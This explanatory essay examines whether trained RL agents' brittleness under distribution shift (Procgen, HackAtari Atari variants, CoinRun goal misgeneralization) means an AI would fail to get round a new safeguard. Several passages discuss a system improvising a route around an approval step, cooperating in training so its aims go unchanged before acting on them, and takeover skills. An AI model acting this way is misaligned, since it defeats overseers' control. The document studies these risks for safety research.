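# What the failures of trained agents in new situations imply about getting round new safeguards

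## The argument from brittleness and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and reward. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a simulated robot body or a computer desktop, and receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, compares the process to teaching a dog to sit by rewarding it when it does.

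Training produces a policy, the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In the work relevant here, the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights, and developers usually freeze them before putting the policy to use.

AI safety researchers want to know how a trained agent will respond to a new safeguard, meaning a restriction or check that was not present in its training. Suppose a company trains an AI system to do office work, and only later adds a rule that a second program must approve every outgoing message. Trained agents have a long record of failing badly when their surroundings change a little, and some people conclude from it that the system probably could not find a way round the approval step. To do so, it would have to act competently in just the sort of situation where trained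 agents tend to be incompetent. This is the argument from brittleness, where brittleness means a large loss of performance under a change that a person would handle easily.

### What can change between training and use

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it now meets. The distribution is how likely each situation is to occur. Lyle's examples come from ordinary machine learning. In one, a hospital replaces an imaging device, and a model trained on the old device's images gets worse at reading the new ones. Developers usually check a model by testing it on some of the collected data that they held back from training, but this will not expose a weakness to any shift they did not foresee and include in the data.

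Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, sort shifts by which part of the task has changed. They take a single step of interaction, in which the environment is in a state s, the agent receives an observation o and takes an action a, the environment moves to a new state s′, and a reward r follows. The probability of the whole step is a product of five factors:

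p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

Each factor can change while the other four stay as they were.

| What changes | Factor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting states | p(s), at the start of an episode | A robot begins work in a different room |
| Observations | p(o \| s) | Its camera is noisier or sits at another angle |
| Running of the policy | p(a \| s, o) | The same network runs at lower numerical precision |
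| Dynamics | p(s′ \| s, a) | The floor is slippery, so the same step leads somewhere else |
| Reward | p(r \| s, a, s′) | The same result now earns a different score |

A new safeguard would most often change the dynamics. For example, the action that used to send a message might now put it in a queue. The safeguard might also change the observations, for instance by showing a notice on the screen. Wibowo and colleagues describe a case in which an agent's starting side and camera both flip, so that its observations look exactly as before and only the results of its own movements can reveal the change. A safeguard that gives no sign until the system runs into it would be similar.

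Their definition also limits what counts as "new". Replacing the rule that governs how obstacles move is a distribution shift, but movement under a fixed rule is not, however different each moment looks. By the same reasoning, a safeguard that switched on and off during training is part of the training environment, and a policy's skill at dealing with it would be little evidence of how the policy would handle safeguards absent from training.

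The damage a shift does depends on which factor changes and on the agent. Wibowo and colleagues cite a benchmark in which a policy trained to make a simulated two-legged body run earned an average return (total reward over an episode) of 5,751. Random noise in its observations cut that to 901, while noise of the same nominal size in its actions cut it only to 3,790, though the two disturbances may not have been equally severe. In a set of simulated robot-hand tasks, an agent called PIE-G still succeeded in 60% of attempts after a drastic change of colours, but in only 16% after a drastic change of camera view. Another agent, VRL3, succeeded in 0% after the colour change and 22% after the camera change. Wibowo and colleagues conclude that a claim of robustness should name the changes that were tested.

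### Measuring the loss, and what the measure leaves out

The common yardstick is the generalization gap: the average score in training environments minus the average score in unseen environments. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write it in this form ("zero-shot" means that the agent gets no further training in the new environments):

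GenGap(π) = R(π, training environments) − R(π, unseen environments)

Suppose an agent practises on 200 levels of a game and averages 9 points on them, then averages 6 on levels it has never seen. The gap between its two scores is 3. A more cautious agent averages 6 on the practice levels and 5.5 on the new ones, so its gap is 0.5. Although the cautious agent scores lower on both sets, Kirk and colleagues note that one might still prefer an algorithm of this sort in a new setting, because its performance there should be closer to its performance in training. But an agent that presses buttons at random averages perhaps 1 point on both sets and has a gap of zero. For that reason, Kirk and colleagues recommend considering the gap alongside the score on unseen environments, never in place of it.

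A more important limitation of the gap for safeguards is that the score falls in the same way whether the agent blunders into walls or travels expertly to the wrong place. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) distinguish these failures in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In a capability failure, the agent no longer acts competently towards any goal under a distribution shift. In goal misgeneralization, it still acts competently, but towards a goal other than the intended one. For example, an agent that learned to fetch a coin at the end of a level runs past the coin once somebody moves it. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress that goal misgeneralization can happen even when the designers specified the reward correctly.

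Langosco and colleagues think an agent that competently pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas capability failures risk only "accidents due to incompetence". People who are reassured by brittleness are assuming that agents' capabilities will fail.

### Three processes that can produce clever behaviour

When an agent does something effective, the cleverness may have come from any of three places, and the argument from brittleness treats them differently.

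Selection during training means keeping behaviour that scored well in the situations sampled. *Selection vs Control*, an essay on what the word "optimization" covers, describes selection in general as a loop: build a candidate (one setting of a network's weights, say), get feedback on how good it is, and try another. Only the final output matters, and poor candidates along the way use up nothing but computing time. The essay contrasts this with control, using the example of a heat-seeking missile, which flies a single path, cannot go back to try another, and must steer by what its sensors pick up as it goes. A policy is trained by selection, but once in use it is in the missile's position.

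Some controllers contain a selection process. A chess program plays one game, in which every move counts, but before each move it compares many possible continuations. Run-time search means comparing possible actions or plans in this way while acting, with the network's weights fixed. A controller can also work without search. According to the essay, a guided missile may track its target with a simple model of the world and still steer by formula, without comparing plans. A search can do no better than the model of the environment it uses. If somebody changed how the knight moves without updating the chess program's rules, the program would keep examining thousands of continuations that could no longer happen.

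In-context adaptation is improvement at a new task from experience held in memory, again with the weights fixed. It needs a policy that takes in some history. Kirk and colleagues point out that a policy can receive only the current state or the whole history of states, actions and rewards, and that access to this history lets it adapt. A robot with such a policy could try a door handle, find that it will not turn, and push the door instead, without any change to its weights. Wibowo and colleagues count in-context adaptation as genuine adaptation, and mention RL², a method whose agents learn task-specific behaviour through their interaction history.

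Further training is different because it changes the weights. A developer who sees an agent fail in a new environment can train it there until it succeeds, but that success is evidence about selection, and little evidence about what the agent could have done without the extra training.

The three processes can nest. Training selects a policy by its score, regardless of how the policy gets that score. It may keep a set of fixed reactions, but it may also keep a network that searches or learns from its own history, if that network did well in the sampled situations.

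### Two ways to defeat a safeguard

For example, a system might meet the company's approval step for the first time, detect that its messages no longer go out, and find another channel. It would do this on the spot, by run-time search or in-context adaptation, in a situation its training did not cover.

A system might instead do whatever its trainers reward while they are adjusting its weights, so that they leave its aims alone, and then act on those aims once it is in use. Langosco and colleagues mention that systems with a wrong goal might deceive their operators because deception serves that goal. *Selection vs Control* associates this kind of planned change in behaviour with explicit planning, which may involve search. According to the essay, a system without inner search might also end up badly misaligned, though not through such a plan.

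Brittleness bears differently on these two possibilities. To improvise a way round the approval step, a system would need competence in unfamiliar conditions, which the failed agents lacked. Biding its time would take place inside the training environment, where its policy is most competent. Whatever it eventually did about the safeguard would still have to work when tried, but the decision to cooperate until then would involve no distribution shift.

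### The argument in premises

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. Training rewards only behaviour in the situations that it sampled.
2. Agents placed outside those situations have mostly failed rather than adapted.
3. Getting round a new safeguard requires adapting outside those situations.

Therefore a trained system is unlikely to get round a new safeguard.

Training rewards only sampled behaviour, almost by definition. The training algorithm raises R(π, training environments) and does not compute the score in unseen environments. This alone does not establish how the policy will behave elsewhere. Kirk and colleagues observe that one could easily design collections of environments in which skill at some members is no help with the others. Any expectation of success in new environments therefore rests on an assumption about how they resemble the old ones, and an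 expectation of failure needs evidence too.

The argument's empirical premise is that trained agents often fail in new situations. Kirk and colleagues report that the field's habit of testing agents in the same environments they trained in has produced policies that do badly on even slightly adjusted levels, and that often fail when only the random seed for the starting conditions changes. Langosco and colleagues say part of the reason is that when training environments lack variety, the algorithms tend to memorize sequences of actions that work only there. Most of the later cases are evidence for or against this premise.

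That record applies to safeguards through the premise that getting round one requires adapting. The premise concerns improvisation, so the argument as it stands does not cover a system that cooperated in training as part of a plan for later. The conclusion is also only probable, so one agent that adapted would not refute it, though a growing class of such agents would. If the argument is sound, developers have a practical reason to keep some safeguards out of training altogether.

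Several writers have made arguments close to this one. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reasoned that a failure in which a system actively does harm has to draw on the system's intelligence, and that gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting weights) makes a network intelligent only in the parts that training exercises. *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, a forum post, quotes him and proposes an "Aligned or Benign Conjecture": an agent too far from its training situations to be aligned (to act as its designers intended) will not act intelligently either. The conjecture is stronger than Christiano's claim. He says that a harmful failure would have to reuse machinery that also runs in training, "just under different conditions", which allows for competent harm in new conditions. The post itself questions the conjecture, since a situation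 may be new to the network as a whole but familiar to the components that do the skilled work. One reply rejects the conjecture outright, arguing that machinery that keeps working need not keep aiming at the same goal. Another adds that the abstractions on which a system's alignment depends may fail sooner than those on which its abilities depend.

*The bullseye framework*, an essay against the expectation of AI catastrophe, reaches a similar conclusion from how developers debug. They remove the flaws that hurt a system in its own domain, and flaws outside that domain survive. The essay therefore expects artificial general intelligence (a system able to do nearly everything a person can) to be "especially flawed" at things nobody built it for, such as conquering the planet. A commenter objected that developers will want systems that are good at strategic planning, cybersecurity, running large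 organizations and getting people to do things, and that these skills cover much of what a takeover would need. On that view, a takeover is closer to what systems are trained to do than the essay supposes. The same dispute could arise over whether a system can get round an approval step, since finding another route when one is blocked is a large part of ordinary office work.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) makes a more recent, related argument from measurements, asking whether very capable models will fail by pursuing unintended goals or by taking nonsensical actions that further no goal. It divides a model's error on a task into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts. The fraction due to variance is called error-incoherence. It is near zero if the model always gives the same wrong answer, and near one if its wrong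 answers vary with no consistent pattern. The effect of model size on error-incoherence differed between experiments, so Hägele and colleagues doubt that scale alone will remove it. They expect AI systems to cause occasional industrial accidents more than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. However, their argument is based on inconsistency between attempts, which can also occur on familiar tasks.

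None of these writers combines the three premises and applies them to a safeguard absent from training. The numbered argument above is a reconstruction from their partial versions.

### Three questions for each case

Knowing only that an agent failed or succeeded is not enough to tell whether an experiment supports the argument. The first question is whether the agent remained competent after the shift. If it did not, the case is a capability failure and counts towards the record that the argument relies on. If it did, the next question is which goal it was competently pursuing, because an agent that runs expertly past the coin scores poorly but is still highly capable.

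The remaining question is whether the agent adapted while acting or through further training. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human, is brittle enough to lose to an opponent that amateurs can beat. That opponent's win shows what training against one fixed target can achieve, since it learned the attack in training rather than working it out during the game. A system with frozen weights, alone with an unfamiliar safeguard, could rely only on run-time search and in-context adaptation.

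## Procgen and simplified Atari: agents tested on new levels and easier games

Much of the evidence that trained agents fail in new situations comes from video games. For years the usual benchmark was the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games, and researchers reported an agent's score on the same game it had practised. They couldn't tell from a high score alone whether the agent had learned to dodge and aim, because an agent that had memorized a good sequence of moves might do as well.

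Telling the two apart takes many levels that the agent has never seen. In procedural generation, a program builds each level from a number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same level, so a researcher can train an agent on the levels from seeds 0 to 199, for example, and test it on those from seed 200 onwards. Both sets follow the same rules, so the generalization gap between them shows how far the agent's skill depended on the particular levels it practised.

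### CoinRun

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built a game called CoinRun to measure this gap. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right (a later experiment moved it). Between them are stationary and moving obstacles that kill the character on contact. The coin is the only source of reward. An attempt ends when the character dies or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 steps. An agent with plenty of training levels learns to play nearly all levels well, so a poor score on new levels does not mean that the game was too hard.

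The team trained nine agents. Eight of them practised on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and the ninth had an unlimited supply, so that almost every attempt was on a fresh level. All nine practised for the same 256 million time steps. The team then measured how often each agent reached the coin on its training levels and on new ones, with no further training. They ran the whole experiment with two neural networks, a small one with three layers and a deeper one that other researchers had designed for an algorithm called IMPALA. The results, in per cent of levels solved, include these:

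| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solved nearly every level they trained on but only two thirds of the new ones, a gap of about 33 points. With 4,000 training levels, the gap was about 12 points for the small network and 2 for the deeper one. The deeper network's gap shrank almost entirely because it got better at new levels, while the small network's shrank partly because its score on the training levels fell by about 9 points.

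With 100 training levels, the deeper network scored almost the same on new levels as the shallower one. It scored higher only when the training set was more varied. An even larger version did better still, although Cobbe and colleagues noticed diminishing returns beyond that size.

Agents needed far more training levels in some games than in CoinRun. Agents trained on 1,000 random mazes solved 92% of them and 68% of new ones, and the two rates did not match until the training set reached 128,000 mazes. In a harder platform game with several coins to collect, agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.0 points on those levels and 2.2 on new ones.

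With the number of CoinRun levels held at 500, several standard techniques against memorization also narrowed the gap, such as covering random patches of the picture with coloured rectangles. Adding randomness to the agent's behaviour, for instance by occasionally replacing its chosen action with a random one, was more effective than any of these. A plausible reason is that a memorized sequence of moves stops working once a random action interrupts it.

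### The sixteen games of Procgen

In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) combined CoinRun with fifteen other games to make the Procgen benchmark. In one game a mouse looks for cheese in a maze, in another a fish grows by eating smaller fish, and in a third a robot digs for diamonds under falling boulders. They recommend 500 training levels for each game's hard setting, and 200 for the easy setting, which is meant for researchers with less computing power. A separate agent learns each game.

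The team trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. As in CoinRun, the agents strongly overfitted the small sets in almost every game, learning features of those levels that did not carry over to new ones. Closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. Past a certain point, adding levels also raised the training score in many games. Cobbe and colleagues think this happens because the mixture of easy and hard levels acts as an unplanned curriculum, in which skills from one level help with the next.

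In one of their experiments, they put the levels in a fixed order, much as in an ordinary Atari game, so that an agent always began on the same first level and moved on only when it finished. Agents became good at the first several levels of most games and seemed to be making progress. But when the team shuffled the order, the agents turned out to have learned almost nothing about levels in general.

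To test the effect of size, the team doubled and quadrupled the number of channels in each layer of the deeper network, which multiplies its weights by about 4 and 16. The larger networks learned faster and did better on new levels, though some games benefited more than others. The small network from the CoinRun study almost completely failed to learn. These findings are evidence against the expectation that brittleness will persist as systems grow, since the larger networks had no more levels to learn from than the smaller ones. But the tests used new levels of familiar games, and the CoinRun table suggests that size helps little when there are very few training levels.

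Scores on new levels also need a floor to compare them with. Procgen's normalized score is

normalized score = (R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

where R is the agent's average score, R_max is roughly the best score possible, and R_min is the score of an agent that learned to play without seeing the screen. In CoinRun the blind agent gets 5 points out of 10, which means that it reaches the coin in about half of the levels. By that standard, the agents that solved 67% of new levels after practising on 100 had covered only about a third of the distance from blind play to perfect play. (The comparison is rough, because the Procgen version of CoinRun is harder. The original painted the character's speed into a corner of the picture.)

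A public competition later in 2020 tested how much better training could help. Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, report that 545 people registered. The organizers ran the finalists' training programs on the sixteen games and four secret ones, for 8 million time steps each, once with 200 training levels per game and once with no limit on levels. On randomly drawn levels, the winning team's agents had a normalized score of 0.61 after training on 200 levels and 0.77 after training without a limit. The organizers' own agents, which used a common algorithm called PPO, scored 0.20 and 0.37.

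The runner-up with 200 levels also used PPO, and reached 0.53 mainly by penalizing large weights and choosing the settings carefully. Much of the baseline's weakness on new levels therefore came from how its developers had set up the training. The entrant who came second with unlimited levels finished eighth with 200, so learning quickly from unlimited levels was a somewhat different skill from making the most of a few.

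These figures date from 2018 to 2020 and should not be taken as a measure of what current agents can do. Researchers still use Procgen, though for quite different purposes. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes training on the first 200 levels and testing on the rest as the standard protocol. In *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025), agents practise inside a learned simulation of the game, which the researchers built from a million recorded steps. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses three of the games to test agents that adapt from experience in memory. Researchers are also still studying what the gap itself measures, as in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026). Because the training data differ so much between these projects, their scores should not be ranked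 together.

### Why an easier game is a cleaner test

A new Procgen level has a different layout but the same rules, whereas a new safeguard would more often change the rules. Tests that change the rules are therefore closer to the question about safeguards, but they are harder to interpret. If speeding up the enemies in a game lowers an agent's score, the agent may have learned the game badly, or the game may simply be harder for anybody. If removing the enemies lowers the score, added difficulty is no longer a good explanation.

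Blüml, Tatai and colleagues base their experiments on this reasoning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). They count a change to a game as a simplification if people do at least as well after it as before. They use HackAtari, a tool for altering Atari games that Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues introduced in *HackAtari* (2024). The games' source code is not public, so the tool rewrites the console's memory while a game is running. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, ten memory cells hold the cars' colours, and setting them all to zero turns every car black. The tool can also stop the cars by changing the cells that hold their movement. The first version of HackAtari had 50 variations of 16 games, and by 2025 it had more than 224 variations of more than 33 games.

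### Pong with an opponent that stands still

In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles that move up and down. The computer opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle is at nearly the same height as the ball most of the time. An agent can therefore judge the ball's height from either the ball or the opponent's paddle, and the reward during training does little to favor using the ball.

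Many agents learned to rely on the paddle, an example of shortcut learning, in which a system uses a cue that accompanies the right answer in training but isn't what makes it right. The shortcut is hard to spot from outside. Researchers sometimes draw importance maps, which mark the parts of the picture that affect an agent's choice. For Pong, the maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that plays properly. Delfosse and colleagues point out that such a map doesn't show how the agent uses what is highlighted.

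HackAtari exposes the shortcut by freezing the opponent's paddle while the ball flies towards the agent, so that the paddle no longer tracks the ball. At every step, the tool checks the ball's direction and, if the ball is approaching the agent, writes the opponent's old position back into memory. The opponent moves again once the agent returns the ball. The ball itself behaves as it did before, so a player who watches it can keep playing the same way.

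A game of Pong goes to 21 points, and the score is the player's points minus the opponent's. Blüml and colleagues tested agents from six learning algorithms, all trained only on the original game. On the simplified version, PPO's score fell from 18 to −15, DQN's from 19 to −15, and C51's from 5 to −13. Two algorithms derived from DQN fell from 19 to −18 and from 20 to −16. Only IMPALA still won, though its score fell from 9 to 6.

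The altered game was not too hard for PPO to learn. In the earlier experiments by Delfosse and colleagues, PPO agents' scores fell from 16.0 to −12.6 when they first met the motionless opponent, but agents that trained against it from the start scored 18.1. Their success came from selection during training, not from adaptation while playing.

Comparing these agents with people takes some care. Blüml and colleagues calculate a performance change from scores above those of an agent that presses buttons at random:

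change = [(new score − random score in new game) − (old score − random score in old game)] / |old score − random score in old game|

The random agent loses both versions of Pong by about 20.6 points. PPO's margin over it therefore fell from 38.6 points in the original game to 5.6 in the altered one, a drop of about 85%. IMPALA's margin fell by about 10%. The human participants, who had only just learned the game, averaged −15.2 against the normal opponent and −12.2 against the motionless one, so their margin rose from 5.4 to 8.4 points, or by about 55%. PPO's score in the altered game was only a little worse than that of these beginners.

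In the terms used here, this failure looks more like a capability failure than goal misgeneralization, which is how Delfosse and colleagues treat it. They describe the agent as having learned to follow the enemy. But the agent misses the ball and loses, and nothing suggests that it is skilfully pursuing some other result. It had a way of estimating the ball's position, and the estimate went wrong. The case therefore supports the argument from brittleness.

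### People and agents on fifteen games

To check that their changes made the games easier, Blüml and colleagues recruited 160 people online and analysed the results of 128, leaving out those who had stopped playing or had technical trouble. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then was scored on 15 minutes of that game, followed by 15 minutes of an altered version. People did much better on the altered version in 11 of the games and somewhat better in two more. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change made police cars follow the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where it replaced the maze.

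These are some of the average scores, before and after each change:

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite: ice floes line up and stay put | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders: shields shift by three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
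| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

DQN and C51 went from around 30 points in Freeway to zero when all the cars were parked, which is about as easy as the game can get. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock down bricks, PPO's score fell by 99% when the paddle and ball had a new colour.

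Kangaroo is weaker evidence than it looks. The player is a mother kangaroo who can climb to her joey and can also earn points by punching monkeys in her way. PPO agents trained on the original game scored nothing once the monkeys were gone. But Delfosse and colleagues also trained PPO from scratch on the version without dangers, and it scored nothing there either. They explain that the agents never found the reward for reaching the end, so they never learned to go there. Removing the monkeys took away the only source of points the agents knew about. A person can see that the goal is to reach the joey, or can at least explore when there are no monkeys to punch.

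Some of the human improvement may come from practice rather than from the game being easier. People always played the altered game last, after about half an hour of practice, and no group kept playing the original game to show how much practice alone would have helped. People could also learn from one attempt to the next during the 15 minutes, which the agents could not. But human practice does not explain why agents trained on 200 million frames of Freeway could no longer cross the road.

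### The agents that lost less

IMPALA is the main counter-example. Across 17 games and some 30 variations, it stayed above human level on average, measured against professional game testers, who are far better than the online participants. But its results varied widely between games. Its score fell by more than half in 10 of the 15 games from the human study, and to zero in Bank Heist, Frostbite, Kangaroo and Seaquest. In other games its score barely fell, or even rose. In the shooting game StarGunner, it scored about 167,000 points before the mountains were removed and 171,000 afterwards, while the online participants scored under 3,000.

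It is unclear why IMPALA held up better. Blüml and colleagues suggest that several features of its training algorithm may explain it, including how it collects experience from many copies of the game at once. The cause could instead be its network, since it is the type that did so well in CoinRun. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the paper describes PPO's network as the small one in one place and as similar to IMPALA's in another.

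Other agents received a list or outline of the objects on the screen instead of the raw picture. SCoBots, which choose actions using decision trees over these objects, lost the least performance, about 20% overall. In Pong, an agent that saw only the objects, with the background blanked out, dropped from 18 to 12 points against the motionless opponent, while ordinary PPO dropped from 18 to −15. Both learned with the same algorithm, so an agent's input affects which shortcuts it picks up.

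An object-based view protects an agent best against changes in appearance. In Boxing, colouring the player red cut ordinary PPO's score from 99 to −1, while the agent with the blanked-out background fell only from 94 to 80. But when the two boxers swapped starting positions, that agent dropped to −53, while ordinary PPO still scored 57. Blüml and colleagues found that all their object-based agents did much worse under most changes to the gameplay, and a new safeguard would usually be a change of that kind.

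### One game and four frames of memory

In Pong, then, a learned shortcut failed as soon as its cue was gone. To recover, an agent would have to notice that its usual play was failing and try something else. The Atari agents' design made this kind of in-context adaptation nearly impossible, because they received only the last four frames of the game, a fraction of a second of play. An agent could see from those frames which way a ball was moving. It could also see from the score at the top of the screen that it was ten points behind, but it had no record of how it lost them.

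The same is true of Procgen. Its designers deliberately made games that need little or no memory, and the standard agents saw one frame at a time. In the random mazes and the harder platform game, agents had memory, which they needed to find their way around a single level. But every attempt in the tests used a randomly drawn level, so agents never got a second try at the same level where they could use what they had learned from the first.

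The Atari agents also had very little variety in training. Each learned one version of one game, much like the Procgen agents that trained on levels in a fixed order and learned almost nothing of general use. An agent whose opponent has always followed the ball has never needed to learn how to play against one that doesn't. Even the Procgen agents with unlimited levels never saw the rules of their game change. Researchers used an agent called AdA to test a separate question, how an agent copes when it has both a memory of earlier attempts and practice on very varied tasks.

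## CoinRun with the coin moved

In the Atari tests, most of the agents that lost points had stopped playing well. Langosco and colleagues ran the first experiments to demonstrate goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps playing well but pursues the wrong goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the best known of these experiments, which is set in CoinRun, to explain how an AI system can end up with a goal that nobody intended.

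### Running past the coin

Langosco and colleagues used PPO to train an agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million time steps. In every level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. The team then tested the agent, with no further training, on levels where the coin could be anywhere the character could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

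During training, an agent that went for the coin and an agent that just went right would have scored the same, so the reward did not favour either. Going right seems to have been easier for the network to learn. The reward was correct, since the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and rewarded it only for that.

The agent's behaviour would also fit a policy of heading for the wall at the end of the level, rather than simply going right. PPO trains an actor, which chooses the actions, together with a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. When Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images of the game, the estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. To test whether the actor was aiming for the wall too, they made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and kept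 moving right through it every time, although the critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh and Nguyen (2024) examined the internal state of a CoinRun agent trained with PPO. Their results suggest that this state did not represent the coin at all.

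### Telling a wrong goal from a loss of skill

Langosco and colleagues give a definition meant to settle whether an agent has a goal in cases like this, where it always runs right. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the test environment, but its behaviour there is better explained as that of an agent pursuing some reward than as that of a device, a fixed rule not optimized for anything.

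To make this exact, let τ be a trajectory, the record of states and actions in one attempt. Two sums give the probability of τ under the two explanations:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d)

The first sum is over the rewards R that an agent might be pursuing, and the second is over possible devices d. The weights η are the plausibility of each reward or device before anybody saw the behaviour. Goal misgeneralization occurs when test reward is low and p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) on average over the policy's test trajectories.

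The same quantities indicate which goal the agent has:

η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R)

A reward gains weight if an agent pursuing it would probably have behaved as the observed agent did. In CoinRun, each time the agent ran past a coin, weight would shift from a reward for reaching the coin to a reward for going right.

Langosco and colleagues tried the definition on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, using four kinds of path that they generated by rule. These are the results (a smaller number in the middle columns means a more probable path):

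| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability that an agent produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes directly to a goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes directly to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders at random unless it crosses a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes directly to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The path to the old location correctly counts as the work of an agent, and the random wandering doesn't. But this was an easy test, because the team designed the paths to be clear examples of each kind. They did not do the calculation for CoinRun, and they say it quickly becomes intractable in large environments. Their conclusion about CoinRun is therefore based on how the agent behaved and on checks such as the passable wall.

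Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the requirement that the system be capable of the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally take this to mean that a little further training or prompting would get it to pursue that goal well, and otherwise they count the case as a capability failure. This makes CoinRun less clear-cut, because an agent that does not represent coins might need a lot of training before it could go after them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also requires that the agent remain capable in the new situations. It calls it "goal-environment ambiguity" when two goals produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere.

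Langosco and colleagues think that two conditions are necessary for goal misgeneralization, though not sufficient:

1. The training environment is varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills.
2. Some other reward, called a proxy, goes along with the intended one in training and comes apart from it in the test.

Without a proxy for the intended goal, an agent could score well in training only by pursuing the goal itself. Langosco and colleagues consider both conditions easy to meet, because almost every real problem requires varied training, and complex environments contain many proxies.

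The first condition also affects how to interpret the record of failures. An agent trained on too few levels often doesn't get far enough in a new one to show where it was heading. Wrong goals become visible, and start to matter, in agents that have already become less brittle.

### Coins collected by accident

An agent that ignores the coin will still collect some, because the coin often lies in its path. To find out how many, Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would run into a coin it could not see. Even the agent trained only on levels with the coin at the end missed somewhat fewer coins than this baseline, so it may have reacted to the coin a little.

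Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment using another training algorithm and a network with memory. They trained ten agents and tested each on 1,000 attempts. These agents also ran to the end of the level and typically ignored the coin, and they earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible. Shah and colleagues conclude that the agents hit coins by chance.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) followed the original training recipe and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. Their baseline was a script that picked at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. It got the coin in 55.50% of levels without any input from the screen. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent's lead of 3.63 percentage points may come entirely from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one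 level, they watched the agent keep jumping against the far wall, with the coin in plain view behind the agent.

Over 200 million steps of training, the agent had learned how to get to the end of a level, but the score no longer measured that. Anyone who saw only these two percentages would think it had learned almost nothing.

Armstrong and colleagues used the experiment to present their proprietary method, ACE. Their program collected pictures, without any reward information, from 50 levels with the coin moved, and proposed two rewards that the designers might have meant. A person could then choose the right one by comparing two images. After 100,000 more steps of training on that reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. This was further training, so it doesn't show that the agent could adapt while playing. But 100,000 steps is a two-thousandth of the original training, which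 suggests that going after coins was not far beyond the agent's existing skills. This is some evidence that CoinRun meets the stricter definition too, although the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and the researchers were promoting their own product.

### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues got similar results in three other games. In the first, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

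In the second game, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in the maze, so location could not serve as a proxy. In the test it had to choose between a yellow gem, which matched the old target's colour, and a red line, which matched its shape. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, leaving out the mazes where the red line blocked the way to the gem). Choosing the gem is goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted lines and not gems, and the agent could not have learned from its training which they wanted.

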